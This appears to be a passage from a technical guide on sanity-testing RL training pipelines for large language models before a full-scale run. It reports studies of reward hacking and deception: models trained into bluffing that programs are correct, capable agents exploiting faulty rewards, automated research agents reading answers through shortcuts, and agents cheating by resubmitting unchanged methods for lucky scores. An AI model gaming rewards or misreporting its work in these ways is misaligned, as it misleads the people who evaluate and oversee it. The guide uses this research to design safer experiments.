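*Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) examined 308 fixed bugs in three libraries for training and running large models on many GPUs: 168 in DeepSpeed, 131 in Colossal-AI and 9 in NVIDIA's Megatron-LM. The most common symptoms were crashes, wrong results and failed installations. Hangs, where the program stops making progress without an error, were the rarest and occurred only in training. The main causes were ordinary mistakes such as misused interfaces and configuration errors, but dividing the work between GPUs added others, such as communication errors. Nearly every cause could produce any of the common symptoms, so knowing the symptom was little help in finding the cause.

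Many of these bugs need several GPUs but not a large model. Megatron-LM crashed when users combined grouped-query attention, in which several attention heads share some of their data, with pipeline parallelism, which gives each GPU some of the model's layers. A tiny model on two GPUs runs the same code. In Colossal-AI, certain settings left the program waiting forever while the machines tried to connect. Reproducing that takes two machines, but any model will do. Another Colossal-AI bug made the data loader return the same prompts over and over while the program ran normally, and a smoke test can catch this by comparing the prompts in the first few batches. (One Colossal-AI script didn't work on a single GPU, so a small test can also fail for a reason that would never affect the large run.)

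The first test at scale can therefore be a run of a few minutes with a tiny model, using the planned number of GPUs and machines and the target run's parallel settings. Such bugs are expensive to find later. About 6% of the reports stayed open for over a month and drew more than ten comments, and Yu and colleagues list the cost of reproducing a bug among the difficulties.

The 308 bugs are a poor guide to silent faults. All of them came from reports that developers had closed with a fix, so faults that nobody noticed are missing.

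Memory faults do need the full-size model, although its weights can be random. With Adam and a common mix of 16-bit and 32-bit numbers, training needs about 16 bytes per parameter:

```
16-bit weights and gradients      2 + 2 bytes
32-bit copy of the weights        4 bytes
Adam's two running averages       4 + 4 bytes

30 billion parameters × 16 bytes = 480 GB
```

Eight 80 GB GPUs have 640 GB of memory in total, which leaves 160 GB for everything else. Part of that holds the scores for every possible next token. The scores for one 8,000-token response, with a vocabulary of 150,000, take up 4.8 GB in 32-bit numbers unless the library computes them in pieces. The scores for an 8-token rollout in the usual smoke test take up 4.8 MB.

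A memory test should block the end token so that every response reaches the length limit. It should also complete two full updates, because PyTorch's Adam doesn't allocate its running averages until the first one.

Memory leaks depend on how long a program runs rather than on the size of the model. A program that leaks 50 MB at every step fills 20 GB after 400 steps, and a tiny model can run that many steps with little compute. A long test also shows how fast the disk fills. One of the Colossal-AI bugs wasted disk space by saving a checkpoint after every epoch (one pass through the data).

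### Expert routing and long responses

A tiny mixture-of-experts model tests the code that sends tokens to experts, but its router is untrained. A real model's router has learned to spread tokens among the experts, and RL can undo this. If a few experts receive most of the tokens, the others hardly learn, and the GPUs that hold those few may run out of memory.

When probability ratios spike in such a model, Verma first checks the largest ratio, the load on each expert and the entropy of the routing, which measures how evenly the router spreads tokens. The entropy is easier to read as an effective number of experts, where fₑ is the share of tokens that goes to expert e:

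```
effective experts = exp( −Σₑ fₑ · log fₑ )
```

If a layer spreads its tokens evenly over 128 experts, the exponential of its routing entropy is 128. If 8 experts share 90% of the tokens equally and the other 120 share the rest equally, it falls to about 15. Detecting a drift toward fewer experts requires at least a small pretrained mixture-of-experts model.

Verma credits GSPO, the GRPO variant with one probability ratio per response, with stopping the collapse that per-token ratios cause in these models. But Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) report in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* that several of their GSPO runs diverged partway through. They could recover by restarting from an earlier checkpoint with an 8-billion-parameter model, but the instability persisted through repeated restarts with Scout, a much larger mixture-of-experts model from Meta's Llama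 4 family. They looked for a bug in their implementation and found none. Both accounts may be right, since the models and software differed. Still, a GSPO run that recovers at 8 billion parameters is weak evidence that a larger one will.

Long responses can hit the length limit as well as increase the training-inference mismatch described earlier. Khatri and colleagues used batches of 768 responses and found that training usually became unstable once 10–15% of responses were truncated, and didn't recover without intervention. Their GRPO run reached this point only after about 6,000 GPU-hours. In their most stable setup, the share of truncated responses stayed below 5% for over 90% of training.

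The larger model, Scout, did better, with a truncation rate below 2% throughout, perhaps because larger models control response length better. A failure caused by truncation in a small model may therefore be a false alarm. A small model that passes after a few hours hasn't trained long enough to reach the stage where the problem starts.

### Settings that work at only one size

Khatri and colleagues also tested computing the model's final layer at 32-bit precision. In an early version of their setup, this raised the estimated ceiling on the share of correct answers from 0.52 to 0.61. In their final setup, called ScaleRL, it made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model but helped again on the larger Scout model. A team that removed every setting without a visible benefit on the smaller model would have lost one that helped the larger model.

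Published settings can also fail in another team's software. The original GSPO paper uses clipping limits on the order of 0.0001. Khatri and colleagues got poor results with limits of that size and better results with 0.004 or 0.005.

The right reward can depend on the model's ability too. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained models to judge whether a program is correct. A model that answers "buggy" has to supply an input on which the program fails, and earns r if a checker accepts it. A model that answers "correct" earns b without any check, so on a buggy program this answer is a bluff that always pays. If the model finds a valid input with probability p, an honest attempt earns p·r on average. To a first approximation, honesty survives the training if

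```
p·r / b > 1
```

They tested this with GRPO in seven conditions, including a logic task with the same structure, on models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. No run above the threshold ended in a collapse into bluffing, and some runs slightly below it survived, because training improved the model's attempts in time. Raising the starting ability also changed the outcome on the logic task. With r/b = 1.39, a model with p = 0.66 survived in none of three runs. After earlier training had raised p to 0.77, the same model survived in all three. (These runs didn't divide advantages by the standard deviation, which would move the threshold.)

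Suppose the small model has p = 0.4, the target has p = 0.8, and r/b is 1.5. Then p × r/b is 0.6 for the small model, which should learn to bluff, and 1.2 for the target, which should stay honest. Raising r/b to 3 to keep the small model honest would put the target at 2.4. Bottman and Oblomkov estimated that on their code task, a ratio above about 2.2 starts teaching the model to call correct programs buggy. At a ratio of 3, their two code models called only about half of the correct programs correct. Nobody has tested either limit on larger models, but p is easy to measure on the target before any training.

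### Exploits that need a capable policy

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) showed that more capable agents often exploit a faulty reward that weaker ones do not. In one of its traffic simulations, the reward was the average speed of all cars, and the intended goal was a short travel time. Small policies let a car merge onto the motorway, but larger ones stopped it on the ramp, which kept the other cars moving fast. In some environments, the score on the intended goal fell abruptly once the agent passed a certain level of ability, so results from smaller agents would not have predicted the drop.

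That work used small simulated tasks, while a more recent example involves language models that do research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 look for better ways to train a strong model on a weak model's labels. The team had first tried to remove shortcuts from the data. In the coding task, programs were labeled correct or incorrect, and one agent worked out how to group them by the model that wrote them and which groups had more correct programs. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), another agent ran the programs against tests and read off the answers.

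A half-billion-parameter policy could hardly have done either. The agents were doing research rather than being trained with RL, so their behavior isn't direct evidence about policies in training. Still, a capable policy with the same tools and a reward for the right label could learn the same tricks.

Before the run, researchers can give a strong agent the task environment and ask it to earn the reward without doing the task. Anthropic's experiment cost about $22 per agent-hour, including the training the agents did, so a day's search by one agent at that rate would cost about $530. Even if the agent finds no exploit, one may exist, and the policy may find it during training. Researchers therefore also need to measure success independently of the reward throughout the run. In one case Verma mentions, the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

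### Predicting the end of a run from its beginning

The best evidence that researchers can predict large RL runs comes from Khatri and colleagues, who spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on it, mostly training the 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics. They fitted this curve to the share of correct answers on problems held out from the training set:

```
R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / ( 1 + (C_mid / C)^B )
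```

C is the compute spent so far, R₀ the starting score and A the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B determines how steeply the score rises. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run closely predicted the score over the next 50,000. On Scout, a fit to the first 16,000 hours predicted the score up to 45,000 hours.

In each case the prediction came from the first part of the same run. Khatri and colleagues did not predict Scout's curve from the smaller model's, and they leave the effect of model size to future work. Their fits also skip roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, or about 19 hours on the 80 GPUs they used for a typical run, so most sanity runs would end before the fitted part of the curve begins.

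The predicted ceiling also depends on the choice of curve. A power law, the usual choice for initial training on text, predicted a ceiling of 1.0 (every answer correct) when fitted to the same run. The curve above predicted 0.645, and the run levelled off near 0.65. Across three repeated runs, the estimated ceiling varied by up to 0.015 either way, so the paper treats differences below 0.02 as noise.

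Their comparisons also show why a short test can pick the wrong method. Allowing 32,000 tokens per response instead of 14,000 slowed early learning but raised the ceiling. Putting their published estimates into the formula, with an assumed starting score of 0.3, gives:

| GPU-hours | 14,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| 16,000 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| 100,000 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

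The curves cross at around 35,000 GPU-hours. Larger batches also improve more slowly at first but level off at a higher score. With small batches, scores on separate benchmarks stopped improving while the score on held-out training problems kept rising, so even a correct prediction of the held-out score would not have revealed that the benchmark scores had stalled.

A short run can show that a method learns, but ranking two methods requires running both long enough to estimate the best performance each can reach. In an alignment comparison, a reward that produces more deception after 100 steps won't necessarily produce more by the end of training.

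### Alignment results that researchers tried on larger models

Emergent misalignment is the clearest case of an effect that appears in models of very different sizes. A model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reports it in models as small as 0.5 billion parameters and in much larger ones. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports it in GPT-4o after training on incorrect advice in any of eight areas, including health, law and science. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice.

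This supports using small models, with two reservations. Researchers saw the effect in GPT-4o before they looked for it at half a billion parameters, whereas an effect first found in a small model has no evidence from a larger one behind it. The training was also supervised fine-tuning, in which small and large models can learn from the same examples. In RL, each policy generates its own training data, so results can differ more between small and large models.

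Bottman and Oblomkov do use RL, but they trained no model above 3.8 billion parameters and say larger scales are untested.

Two projects with automated researchers at Anthropic tried methods from small models on larger ones, with different results. In the first, Wen and colleagues used a 0.5-billion-parameter teacher and a 4-billion-parameter student. The best methods they tuned by hand closed 23% of the gap between the teacher and a student trained on correct labels, while the automated researchers closed 97%. Wen and colleagues then adapted one of the automated researchers' ideas to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training software and data. It improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

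This is only one failed attempt, and it changed the model, the data and the software at the same time. Anthropic calls the idea the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues call it one of the best and give it a score of 78%. The method that scored 97% may therefore never have been tried at scale. The idea relies on the student's own preference between two answers, which was too weak on the production data to correct many labels. As with p in the bluffing experiments, a team could measure that preference on the target model before adapting the method.

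In the second project, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents looked for training methods that reduce ten unwanted behaviours, including deception and flattery. They worked on models with 2 to 7 billion parameters and mainly used fine-tuning and preference optimization. For each behaviour, the researchers then applied one of the best methods to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the improvement on a held-out benchmark persisted in all ten cases.

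They had used that benchmark to choose which method to test, so some of the improvement may be selection. An automated audit through multi-turn conversations, which played no part in the choice, also found improvements on the larger models for almost every behaviour. This is good evidence for a modest increase in size. Going from a half-billion-parameter sanity run to a 30-billion-parameter target is a factor of 60. (The agents also reduced these behaviours in a 72-billion-parameter model and an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, but those were new searches on the large models, so they say nothing about transfer.)

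The difference between the two projects may partly come from how the agents searched. Chen and colleagues had their agents improve three to five benchmarks at once, and found that the results didn't generalize when the agents optimized only one. The agents in the first project optimized on a single dataset. Testing a method on several tasks at small scale takes much less compute than a failed trial on a large model.

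### What a pass is worth

How much a pass should reassure a team depends on how often its code has serious bugs and how many of these the tests catch. Nobody has good figures for either in language-model RL, so the numbers below are purely illustrative. Suppose 30% of pipelines have a serious bug, and the tests catch 60% of these bugs and never reject correct code. Then

```
pipelines with a bug that pass    0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12
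correct pipelines that pass                     0.70
chance of a bug after a pass      0.12 / 0.82 = 15%
```

If a bug would waste a $50,000 run, the tests save 0.30 × 0.60 × $50,000 = $9,000 on average, before their own cost. The result depends heavily on the share of bugs they catch:

| Share of bugs caught | Chance of a bug after a pass | Average saving |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 26% | $3,000 |
| 60% | 15% | $9,000 |
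| 90% | 4% | $13,500 |

A team can estimate this share by planting bugs, but only for the kinds of bug it thinks of planting.

A second set of tests helps only if it catches different bugs. Two independent sets that each catch 60% would lower the chance that a serious bug remains after a pass to about 6%. If both sets miss the same bugs, which is likely when both use small models, the chance stays at 15%. Suppose two thirds of serious bugs can appear at small scale and the tests catch 90% of those, or 60% of all serious bugs. After a pass, five out of six remaining bugs cannot appear at small scale, so additional money is better spent on a test at larger scale.

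The $9,000 covers only wasted compute. A bug that produces a convincing false result can do more harm than a wasted run, because other researchers may build on that result.

### The smallest test for each fault

Except where noted, the table assumes that each test uses the target run's settings for everything but model size and run length.

| Fault | Smallest test that can reveal it |
|---|---|
| Advantages with the wrong sign | A hand-worked example with a few rollouts |
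| Reward code that accepts wrong answers | Fixed responses with known scores, no model |
| A group's mean reward computed separately on each GPU | Tiny model on two GPUs |
| Crash from a combination of parallel settings | Tiny model on the fewest GPUs those settings allow |
| Machines that never connect | Tiny model on two machines, then on all of them |
| Memory leak | Tiny model for several hundred steps |
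| Out of memory on long responses | Full-size model with random weights, maximum length, two updates |
| Router that favours a few experts | Small pretrained mixture-of-experts model, short training run |
| Large training-inference mismatch at the start | Target model, a few hundred full-length responses, no training |
| Reward payoffs that don't suit the model's ability | Untrained target model, a few hundred responses |
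| Instability from truncation | Small pretrained model, target length, thousands of GPU-hours |
| Methods that change rank with more compute | Both methods, run long enough to estimate their ceilings |
| Exploit that needs a capable policy | A strong agent searching for exploits, then the target run itself |

The tests in the right-hand column won't always reveal the fault. Only those in the last two rows, and perhaps the one on truncation, need a budget close to the target run's.

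### Deciding whether to start the large run

The team should write down its thresholds before it sees the results. Verma calls such a checkpoint a *promotion gate*. Bottman and Oblomkov similarly recorded a prediction for one set of three runs before the runs had finished. They used a model of the training to estimate that each run had a 4–13% chance of staying honest by their criterion, and none of the three did.

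A threshold has to allow for noise. Verma describes an evaluation whose ranking changed when he expanded it from 36 examples to 500. At 50% accuracy, the standard error is about 8 points with 36 examples and about 2 with 500.

Rerunning a failed test until it passes defeats the purpose of the test. If a faulty pipeline has a 10% chance of passing a noisy test, it has a 41% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. Chen and colleagues confirmed 39 cases of cheating by automated researchers, and in 26 of them an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of getting a higher score by luck. A simple rule is to allow a second attempt only after someone has found and fixed a cause of the failure, or to set the number of runs in advance and use their average.

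Each run also needs a record that a program can compare with the next one. It should contain:

- the exact version of the team's code and of every library;
- the model, tokenizer, chat template and dataset;
- all training and sampling settings, including precision and the division of work between GPUs;
- the random seeds and the hardware;
- the thresholds, and the result of every test.

Comparing the record of the last small run with the plan for the large one shows what the small run didn't test. Each difference should be intentional and have a row in the table above. Accidentally changed lines are a common source of bugs. In the 308-bug study, configuration errors were among the main causes, and 48% of the fixes took ten lines of code or fewer. For the same reason, a pass should apply only to the code that passed. In Chen and colleagues' system, any edit to an approved method cancels the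 approval, and the evaluator won't score the method until a monitor has checked it again.

The decision to add a run at an intermediate size depends partly on cost. Training compute grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so if the 30-billion-parameter target costs $50,000, a 4-billion-parameter model costs about $6,700 for the same number of tokens and $1,700 for a quarter of them. After a pass in the example above, the expected loss from remaining bugs is 14.6% (unrounded) of $50,000, or about $7,300. The $1,700 run therefore pays for itself if it catches more than 23% of those bugs. It should have the target's architecture type, response length and parallel settings, because another small dense model would mostly repeat the earlier tests.

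For a claim about behaviour, testing intermediate sizes also shows whether an effect grows or shrinks as models get larger. Three sizes are much more informative than two, but Pan and colleagues found abrupt changes, so even a smooth trend can stop at the next size.

The last checks take place in the first steps of the large run. The truncation limits below are based on what Khatri and colleagues observed. The other thresholds are suggestions for each team to adapt.

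| Check | Continue if |
|---|---|
| Score of the untrained model | It is within two standard errors of the expected value |
| Groups with mixed rewards | At least a fifth of groups in the first ten batches are mixed |
| Training-inference mismatch | It is no larger than in the intermediate run |
| First update | The gradient norm is finite and above zero, and the sampler receives the new weights |
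| Input to the reward code | It contains no hidden reasoning, in any environment |
| Twenty rewarded rollouts | A person agrees with all the rewards |
| Truncated responses | Fewer than 5% are truncated; pause the run at 10% |
| Memory and time per step | Neither rises steadily over the first 50 steps |
| Restart from an early checkpoint | The next two steps match the uninterrupted run |

If these checks take up 2% of the run and catch half of the remaining bugs, they save about $3,600 on average. The program should pause automatically when a numerical check fails. The reversed sign at OpenAI went unnoticed because the training ran overnight.

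The same table shouldn't include a threshold for the behaviour under study, because early behaviour can be misleading. In Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments, two runs that differed only in their random seed looked alike for 30 steps, but only one was mostly honest at the end, and its honesty had first fallen further than the other's. Honesty also fell at first in runs slightly above the threshold. On the logic task, it fell from 99% to between 84% and 94%, then recovered to between 94% and 98%. On the code task, it fell almost to zero and was still recovering when training ended. A researcher who stopped such a run at its lowest point would have reported that the reward teaches the model to bluff.
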